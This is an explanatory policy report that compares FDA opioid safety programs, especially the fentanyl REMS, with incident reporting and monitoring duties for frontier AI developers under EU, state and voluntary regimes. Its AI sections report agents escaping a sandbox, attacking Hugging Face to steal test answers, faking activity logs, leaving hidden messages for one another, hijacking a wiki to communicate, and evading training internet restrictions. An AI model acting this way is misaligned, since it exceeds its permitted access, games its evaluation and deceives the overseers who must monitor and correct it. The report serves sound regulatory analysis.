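# Opioid Safety Programs and the Monitoring of Frontier AI Models After Release

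## Duties after a drug is approved or a model is released

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it oversees those medicines for as long as they stay on the market. A drug's maker must report harm that follows its use, carry out further studies if the FDA orders them, and, for some of the riskiest drugs, run a safety program. These duties largely failed for opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl. Lawmakers are now writing similar duties for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Why did the duties fail for opioids, and what should the people writing duties for AI learn from that?

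The failure came during a public health disaster. In *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, put deaths from prescription opioid overdoses at more than 232,000 between 1999 and 2018. Opioids of all kinds killed nearly 47,000 people in 2018, and about a quarter of those deaths involved a prescription drug. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted close to 80,000 opioid deaths in 2023, before a sharp fall in 2024. Illegally made fentanyl caused most of the later deaths, but prescriptions still matter because many people who abuse opioids first took them as a legal medicine.

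### Approval, the label and what trials miss

Before approval, a drug's maker tests it on people in three phases of clinical trials, each larger than the last, and sends the results to the FDA. Much of this work falls to the company, which develops the drug, runs the trials and compiles the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. No drug is free of risk. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the standard for approval as a judgement that a drug's known benefits outweigh its known risks.

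That judgement applies to the specific uses listed on the FDA-approved label, which also gives doses and warnings. Doctors may generally prescribe the drug for other purposes, and this off-label use is common and often reasonable. They may therefore give the drug to patients quite different from those for whom the FDA weighed its benefits and risks. According to the FDA, however, the law bars the drug's maker from advertising unapproved uses.

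Even for the approved group, trials leave a lot unknown. Medical Xpress (2017) summarised a study in the medical journal JAMA of more than 200 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Nearly a third later had a safety event, such as a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or a public safety notice. Most of the pivotal trials, on which approval is based, enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less.

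If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that a trial giving it to 1,000 people will include no case. If a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer that harm. Trials can also miss an increase in a common illness. Some people in any large trial have heart attacks anyway, so a handful of extra ones can look like chance.

Trial patients also differ from the people who later take the drug. The National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* points out that investigators pick participants to make the results clearer, which is a legitimate aim, but later patients may have several illnesses and several other prescriptions. With opioids, the FDA also can't learn much about how many people will crush the tablets, take too many or sell them from a short trial on supervised patients.

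### Vioxx and the law of 2007

The case that changed the law involved a different painkiller, Merck's rofecoxib (Vioxx), which the FDA approved in 1999 for arthritis and other pain. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* includes a short history of what followed. In June 2000 the FDA received a trial in which 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent on naproxen, an older drug. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial could not confirm or rule out because it had no placebo group. Warnings about heart attack and stroke went onto the label in April 2002. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial showed a raised risk after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month. Many pivotal trials follow their patients for only six months.

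The death toll is known only from estimates, not from counts of identified victims. David Graham, a drug safety reviewer at the FDA, told Congress that as many as 55,000 Americans might have died, according to Scientific American's *Avoiding Another Vioxx*. *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016) puts the number at more than 60,000.

Part of the trouble was that the FDA had few powers once a drug was on sale. It could negotiate with the maker over a new warning but could not impose one, and in most cases it could not order a new study. It could withdraw approval, but patients who depended on the drug would lose it, so the threat could "ring hollow", as the National Academies put it. The GAO counted ten safety withdrawals between 2000 and early 2006, all made voluntarily by the makers. The FDA had used its emergency power to suspend a drug as an imminent hazard once, in 1977, against the diabetes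 drug phenformin.

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Among other things, the act let the FDA require a drug's maker to run a safety program in addition to the label, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). This was meant to give the FDA an option between warning about a drug and withdrawing it. It also let the FDA approve some dangerous but useful drugs that it would otherwise have had to refuse.

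### What a REMS contains, and who does the work

The only compulsory part of the statute, the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, is a timetable for assessments. The maker must assess the program by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, and more often if the program calls for it. The FDA can add any of the following.

- A leaflet for patients, usually a Medication Guide in plain language.
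- A plan for informing doctors and pharmacists, for example by letter or through professional societies.
- Special packaging or a safe means of disposal, for drugs that carry a risk of overdose or abuse.
- Training or certification for everyone who prescribes the drug.
- Certification for the pharmacies, clinics or hospitals that dispense it.
- A rule that patients may receive it only in certain places, such as hospitals.
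- Proof of a safe-use condition before each patient gets the drug. The example in the FDA's *What's in a REMS?* is a signed agreement between doctor and patient for a drug that can cause birth defects, so that both know a negative pregnancy test must come first.
- Monitoring of each patient, such as regular eye tests for a drug that can damage vision.
- A registry that enrols every patient.

The last six are "elements to assure safe use", which the FDA may impose only on a drug that it would otherwise refuse or withdraw. They must also be proportionate to the risk and not unduly burden patients' access. The agency has become more sparing with REMS overall. Worthy reports that from 2011 it began releasing 145 drugs from the 222 programs it had originally authorised. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* counts 51 drugs or drug classes with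 the stricter elements in January 2021, and adds that little is known about how much these programs make drug use safer.

The FDA's program for fast-acting fentanyl required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified, while its program for long-acting opioids such as OxyContin relied mainly on optional training for doctors.

In every REMS, though, the drug's maker carries out most of the steps. The FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* sets out the sequence. The FDA decides that a drug needs a program and tells the maker what it must achieve. The maker drafts the program and, once the FDA approves it, puts it into practice. Then the maker, often through contractors, gathers evidence on whether the program works and sends the FDA an assessment of how far the program is meeting each of its goals. FDA staff check the assessment, including the statistics, and can demand changes, but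 the company has chosen, collected and arranged most of the evidence they check.

The case for this division of labour is that the maker knows the drug and its supply chain, and bears the cost of a product from which it profits. The weakness is that a company whose sales would suffer from a tighter program also produces much of the evidence on whether the program needs tightening. Even an honest company may measure whatever is easiest to measure.

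Under the U.S. Code, the FDA has 180 days to act on most proposed programs and changes to programs. The law sets no fixed deadline for reviewing the maker's assessments and requires only that the FDA review them "promptly"; the agency has set itself a goal of six months. If the FDA misses a deadline to act on a proposed change, the approved program stays in force, so the delay doesn't hurt the maker, and patients keep only the protection they already had.

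### Shared programs and the second regulator

Several companies often sell versions of the same drug, or closely related drugs. If each ran its own program, every pharmacy would have to deal with separate forms, training courses and websites, so makers can join a shared program with common rules and often a contractor to pool the data. Both opioid programs were shared. The one for long-acting opioids began in 2012 with 16 drugs from 8 makers, and by 2017 it covered 67 drugs from 33 makers. For generic copies of a drug with the stricter elements, the law once made a single shared program the default. Since 2019, a generic maker has been allowed to run its own program if it achieves the same level of safety, but the FDA can require a shared one if no separate program would be adequate.

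Pooling data from several products saves work, but it can hide a bad product among better ones. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, five years of assessments of the fentanyl program had shown FDA reviewers that doctors were prescribing the program's drugs off-label. The reviewers could not tell whether one particular product was responsible, because the makers had sent combined figures. They had to ask for separate reports by product in the next annual assessment.

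The FDA shares federal responsibility for opioid safety with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Department of Justice. The DEA polices diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal sale or use. It registers the companies, doctors and pharmacies that handle controlled drugs, and it sets yearly production quotas for substances such as oxycodone and fentanyl. Roughly, the FDA deals with doctors who misunderstand a drug's label, while the DEA deals with those who sell prescriptions. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later admitted deceiving the DEA.

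### Frontier models and post-deployment monitoring

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them for tasks such as writing software, drafting legal documents and answering medical questions, often through products that other companies build on them.

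Developers test frontier AI models before release, but the tests fall short for reasons similar to those that limit drug trials. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, note that a model may perform differently in a new setting or when someone connects it to a web browser, and that nobody can foresee every use, including interactions between two AI systems. Developers also learn little about harm to society at large from exam-style tests of what a model can do.

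Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence on how a released model is used, how it behaves and what harm follows. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides that evidence into three kinds, and different parties hold them.

*Model integration and usage* information covers which companies build on a model, in which industries and places, and how heavily they use it. The best source is usually the host, the company whose servers run the model. *Application usage* information, such as request logs and misuse reports, shows what people do with the products built on the model. Application developers receive this data directly. Hosts process it too, but their customers often expect them not to look at it. *Impact and incident* information covers accidents, near misses and slower effects such as lost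 jobs. Much of it is not in any company's records, so someone has to survey the people affected or collect reports from them.

Hiring shows why a regulator needs all three sources. A host's data might reveal that dozens of recruitment firms rely on one model. The firms' logs would show whether the model tidies up CVs or ranks candidates, but only evidence about the applicants could show whether it rejects people because of their names. A regulator with just one of these sources could easily miss the problem or blame the wrong company. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can run the model on their own machines, and there may be no large host to provide data.

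Stein and colleagues want governments to lead this monitoring, and they cite the FDA's monitoring of drugs as a precedent that has been at least partly effective. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. The opioid programs are a hard test of the FDA precedent because the agency had legal powers, specific companies it could hold responsible, and years of reports. AI law is at an earlier stage, although the European Union's AI Act already requires some reporting on models after release.

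### Breach, formal compliance and design failure

Duties after approval or release can fail in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on how they failed. For example, a hypothetical law might require an AI developer to report every three months how often people use its model to write scam messages.

A **breach** is the breaking of a duty. The developer's staff find 9,000 scam messages and the company reports 900.

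**Formal compliance** means meeting the letter of a duty without serving its purpose. For example, if a law lets a developer choose how to search for scams, the developer could search only for messages containing the word "scam", find twelve, and file an accurate report on time.

A **design failure** occurs when a duty would miss its purpose even if everyone followed it honestly. For example, a law might cover only the developer's own chat product, while scammers work through other companies' applications. The developer could search hard and report everything it finds, and the regulator would still learn almost nothing about the scams.

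Penalties can deter a breach if someone is likely to detect it. They do much less in the case of the twelve messages, where the developer has broken no rule. In that case, the regulator needs a say in the method or access to the underlying records. If the duty itself is badly designed, even complete honesty from the developer does not help, and someone has to rewrite the duty. These categories can overlap, because a loosely drafted duty is easy to comply with in form only.

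As of September 2019, the FDA had not determined that any drug maker had violated either opioid Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Its officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that a REMS can miss its goals because of unforeseen circumstances, through no fault of the maker, and that the agency would then generally modify the program. That is a fair response to a design failure, but a weak one to a company that files what the rules require while avoiding the measurements that would show harm. The two cases can look much the same to the regulator.

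## What frontier AI developers must monitor and report

As of December 2026, two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require frontier developers to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent, although six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. Most reporting duties begin only after severe harm, and the developer usually makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies.

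### The European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", models so capable that a failure could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Article 55 requires the providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025.

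Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for the reports that the Act requires only without "undue delay". Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and a company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the time the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for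 a death and fifteen for the other serious harms. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the company's response.

The Code also contains the most detailed duty to monitor. Signatories must gather evidence about their models after release, through methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They use this evidence in a risk report on each model, which they send to the AI Office and, for their most capable models, generally update every six months. However, each company chooses which methods to use, and one that chose badly or cynically could end up with a method as weak as that of the hypothetical developer who looks for scams by searching for the word "scam".

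Outsiders see little of this reporting. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company met its deadline. The spokesperson also said the Commission expects reports to be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

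### California and the states that followed it

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Some of its duties apply only to large developers (more than $500 million in yearly revenue), but every covered developer must report incidents. A very capable model can fall outside the law if its developer finds a way to train it with less computation.

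Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following.

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The California State Assembly's 2025 analysis of the bill describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
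- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has come to harm.

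The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that leaves out names.

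Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks but sets no particular standard for the published documents. By contrast, the FDA must approve a drug's safety program before the maker puts it into practice.

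Lawmakers amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreement on the act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports.

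Illinois adopted its own version, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says members of the public will also be able to report incidents. Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 requires yearly outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says developers must publish a high-level summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it.

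The 72-hour deadline is a fifth of the time California allows. But Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadline makes no difference for events outside that definition.

### The hack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access, but they found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack,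 according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had already doubted that it would. Nobody was injured, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company. But it was much harder to argue that the attack showed a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

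More evidence of deception came out in late August, after the hearing, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The Office of Emergency Services still defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, since a state agency has little use for a report on every stolen password. But in this incident hundreds of agents escaped from their developer and attacked another company, which is probably among the events a regulator of frontier AI would most want to know about.

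Arnold and Llerena also argue that often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. A report is supposed to provide the information for that investigation, but under the deception clause the developer needs the investigation's results to know whether it must report.

This is a design failure in the sense used earlier, because OpenAI could have followed the reporting rule honestly and California would still have received no report. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). But an ordinary California bill passed that summer would not take effect until January 2027, so the existing definition still applied when OpenAI had its next incident in September.

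### Federal law and the White House Accord

The White House has asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a national rule, without creating a new regulator. In July 2026, AGORA, a database of AI policy, listed the proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In September, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

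President Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must obey the state laws unless Congress or a court sets them aside. Another order, of 2 June 2026, led to a voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models. The government had not published the framework by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release. The letter described a confidential process that gives the government priority access. If developers have agreed to report incidents through that process, outsiders cannot check whether they do.

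The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of six companies on 29 September 2026, is public but voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the problems are fixed. The controls should cover hacking by the models, as well as risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

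The Accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement for an external auditor by signing a contract with one.

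Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the Accord resembles a drug safety program in which the manufacturer sends its assessments to its own board instead of the FDA.

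| Rules | Who is covered | What triggers a report | First report due | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, since August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk (by default, above 10^25 operations) | Death or other serious harm; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No automatic publication of incident reports |
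| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar authority if urgent | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |
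| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Same definition as California | 72 hours; 24 if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Summaries of yearly audits, from 2028 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Six signatories | None set | None set | The company's own board committee | Timetable for safety controls |

### OpenAI's September pause under each set of rules

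On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Later in October, the company said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

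On those facts, nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, but the company took the event seriously enough to halt some of its most valuable work for 11 days. Did the company have to tell anyone? To make the dates concrete, suppose it discovered the problem on the day of the pause.

**European Union.** If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 September. One reason to report it is that a model defeated a security control, but using a chatbot without permission is far from the kinds of harm that make an incident serious under the Act. The rules also may not have covered the model, because the Act applies to models put on the EU market and this one was still in training. However, the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki, but in that case its agents had taken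 over someone else's website.

**California.** The deadline would have been 5 October, and again only the deception clause could apply. The September event fits that clause better than the July attack did in one respect, because the agent was in a training run rather than a test. Getting around the restriction looks like deception if the agent disguised its traffic to fool a filter, but probably isn't if it simply found a route that someone had forgotten to block. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's officials had decided that an attack on another company fell below the threshold, so they would be unlikely to demand a report about a visit to a chatbot. The event might appear in OpenAI's next summary of risks from internal use, which state officials may share only with people who have a specific need to know.

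Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force. If they had been, and if the event had met the same definition, a report would have been due on about 23 September. According to the governor's description of the New York law, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so the deadline does not run while the developer is still deciding.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord nine days into the pause. The Accord directly addresses this kind of event, since the companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways. But OpenAI would report the event to a committee of its own board, with no deadline.

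OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to tell any American authority, but it arguably had a duty to tell the AI Office. It still disclosed the pause publicly within about a week, which deserves some credit. But a developer with worse intentions could have kept quiet and had a respectable legal argument for doing so.

Nearly every answer depended on a judgement about whether the agent had been deceptive, how serious the breach was, what it implied about catastrophic risk or when the company discovered it. OpenAI was best placed to make these judgements, and outsiders could not easily check them. Even whether the state laws cover a model depends on the developer's own count of its training computation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal obligations, notes that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and sometimes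 goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could honestly decide that an event was serious enough to stop training but did not have to be reported, and a regulator could not dispute that decision unless it learned about the event.

### What no regime requires

None of these rules requires a developer to send a regulator routine figures on how people use its models, such as how many businesses build on them, in which industries, or how often users try to do something dangerous. The EU comes closest, because companies that signed the Code must monitor their models and update their risk reports. Those reports can include evidence about use, but the Code does not prescribe a set of figures that the AI Office could compare between companies or from year to year.

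No regulator has standing access to developers' logs either. The European Commission can demand information from a provider and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself. California has had to use more general powers. Its attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the security of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state has also sued over the July attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

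The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but it sets no standard for how closely the developer must monitor its models, so a company that monitors them carelessly will discover less and have less to report.

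The reporting requirements also mostly leave out near misses. Signatories of the Code must mention a near miss if their monitoring connects it to a serious incident, but they don't have to report one that leads to nothing worse. The state laws contain no general requirement to report near misses.

There are arguments against requiring developers to report more. Usage data can expose trade secrets and private conversations, and too many trivial reports could make the important ones hard to find. Badly designed duties can also discourage safety work. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, if it must report only their results and no rule sets how thorough they must be. Their suggestions include minimum requirements, confidential handling, and periodic reports instead of rushed ones before each release.

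The maker of a drug with a REMS must submit its assessments on schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong. A large AI developer in California must also report regularly on the models it uses internally, but it does not have to send the state regular evidence about what happens when everyone else uses them.

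## The fentanyl program: surveys and signed statements as evidence of safety

The makers of fast-acting fentanyl had to regularly send the FDA evidence about what happened after their drugs went on sale. For the first three years, most of their evidence on safe prescribing came from surveys of what doctors, pharmacists and patients knew, and the answers were fairly good. Then the FDA asked for an analysis of insurance records, which suggested that about half the patients did not meet the most important condition for taking the drugs safely.

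A survey answer is a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the outcome that matters. Regulators need some proxies, because an outcome such as overdose may be rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to one cause. But someone has to check that the proxy is still correlated with the outcome. In the fentanyl program, the manufacturers supplied most of the proxies and had little reason to check this.

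### How the program worked

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) drugs are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes them as 50 to 100 times more powerful than morphine. The FDA approved them only for breakthrough cancer pain, meaning flares of pain that a patient's regular opioids do not control. Patients must also be opioid-tolerant, which means they have taken a minimum daily dose of another opioid, such as 60 milligrams of oral morphine, for at least a week. At any dose, a TIRF drug can fatally suppress breathing in anyone who is not opioid-tolerant.

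The FDA approved the safety program on 28 December 2011, and it started the following March. It had five main steps.

1. Doctors and other prescribers took a training course on the drugs and enrolled in the program. They had to repeat the training every two years.
2. Pharmacies also had to train and enrol, and only certified pharmacies could dispense the drugs.
3. The doctor and the patient signed an agreement stating that the patient understood the risks. They renewed it every two years.
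4. Before giving the drug to an outpatient, the pharmacy needed evidence that the program's conditions for safe use were in place.
5. A group representing the manufacturers surveyed samples of doctors, pharmacists and patients. It reported to the FDA after six months, after a year and then annually.

The program's goals included getting the drugs "only to appropriate patients", preventing dangerous switches from one TIRF drug to another, and keeping the drugs away from children. By the fifth year it had enrolled about 8,000 prescribers, 43,000 pharmacies and 42,000 patients.

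Despite these requirements, much of the evidence consisted of people's own statements about what they understood. The FDA did not require doctors to document a patient's tolerance with each prescription until it redesigned the program years later.

One of the signed statements also lost most of its value as evidence early on. In the original agreement, the doctor declared, "My patient is opioid tolerant." The manufacturers' group and some doctors complained that this line and a requirement that the patient be using opioids around the clock restricted clinical judgement too much. After the 12-month assessment, the FDA replaced the line with a sentence that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are those who" and listed the qualifying doses.

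A doctor who signed the first version for a non-tolerant patient made a false statement about that patient, but could sign the second truthfully because it only defined a term. The FDA had a legal duty not to unduly burden patients' access, and a rigid rule can exclude someone in real pain. But the agency could have let doctors explain exceptions in writing, which would have left a record of how many there were.

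### Three hundred answers at a time

Most of what the public knows about the program's first five years comes from a records request that Rollman, Heyward and colleagues date to September 2012. Their paper, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), draws on 4,877 pages of reports, reviews and letters. The FDA released 3,812 pages in January 2018, and the researchers obtained the rest by appealing the redactions. One of them, Caleb Alexander, held equity in a consultancy whose clients included plaintiffs in opioid lawsuits, but the paper contains no new statistics, and its figures come from the manufacturers and the FDA.

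For each survey, the manufacturers' group contacted enrolled people by post, fax and email and stopped at about 300 responses from each type of participant. It paid doctors $125, pharmacists $50 and patients between $25 and $50. Across five surveys, 5.8 percent of the prescribers it contacted took part (1,508 of 25,995), as did 4.4 percent of pharmacists and 10.4 percent of patients. These rates understate people's willingness to take part, because the group closed each survey once it had enough responses. The reports also never compared the people who responded with those who didn't, which is a more serious problem because doctors who routinely ignore a drug's label have good reason to skip a survey about it.

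In the 12-month survey, 87.4 percent of prescribers correctly answered that non-tolerant patients must not receive TIRF drugs. According to Rollman and colleagues, the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65 percent would count as adequate understanding, while the Inspector General lists a goal of 80 percent. The result exceeded both. The FDA had set no numerical target for reducing overdoses, addiction or any other harm the program was supposed to prevent.

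Some of the other answers were worrying. In the 24-month survey, 119 of 302 prescribers (39 percent) said they prescribed TIRF drugs for chronic pain that did not come from cancer. An FDA reviewer could not tell whether these prescribers didn't know what the label said or knew and disagreed. In August 2014 the FDA asked the manufacturers to add a question about the reasons. The next report did not include it, so the FDA asked again, and the manufacturers provided the answers in the 48-month report in December 2015. By then, 106 of 310 prescribers said they prescribed the drugs for such pain. The most common reasons were that the drugs worked well, that they worked fast and that other medicines had failed.

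The people who gave those reasons had made a choice, and more training on the label would probably not have changed many of their minds. Getting one question onto a survey took 16 months, and the answers undermined the idea that the program could work mainly through education.

The 60-month survey stopped asking prescribers what they did and asked instead which uses the label approved. 78 percent answered correctly about chronic non-cancer pain. A year earlier, 65 percent had said they did not prescribe for it. The Inspector General's report prints the five years of results in a single row: 54, 59, 62, 65 and 78 percent. The 13-point jump at the end of this otherwise steady rise came when a question about knowledge replaced one about behaviour.

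### What the insurance records showed

On 3 August 2015, nearly three and a half years after the program began, the FDA asked the manufacturers to analyse claims data, which are insurers' records of the prescriptions they pay for. The analysis counted patients as opioid-tolerant only if they had filled an opioid prescription that was at a high enough dose and covered at least the seven days before the TIRF prescription. By that test, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51 percent) were not opioid-tolerant. A year later, an analysis by product found that the share ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent.

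The Inspector General gives a lower figure, 42 percent, for the data that the FDA obtained during the same 48-month review. Neither report explains the difference, but the two figures may count different things. The 42 percent were not tolerant "when they were first prescribed" a TIRF drug, while Rollman and colleagues describe the 51 percent only as patients receiving one. If the larger figure also covers later prescriptions, it could include patients who were tolerant at first but no longer met the definition after a break in their other medicine. The manufacturers may also have sent more than one version of the analysis.

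Claims data miss opioids that a patient paid for in cash or received in hospital, so some people who looked non-tolerant were probably tolerant. The FDA later asked the manufacturers to validate the method. But even if it misclassified half of the 12,916 patients, more than 6,000 non-tolerant people, a quarter of the total, would still have been taking a drug that could stop their breathing.

The best evidence that the program did some good comes from an independent study, which also found a smaller problem. William Fleischman and colleagues analysed prescriptions from 2010 through 2014 under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. According to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*, about 30 percent of first TIRF prescriptions in 2010 through 2012 went to patients without known tolerance. Prescriptions filled by such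 patients dropped by 22.5 percent after the program began, and then by about 2 percent a month.

The same study found that 72 percent of the prescriptions were for people without cancer. The FDA never asked the manufacturers for that number during the program's first five years, although Fleischman's team could work it out from claims already held by Medicare, which is part of the same department as the FDA.

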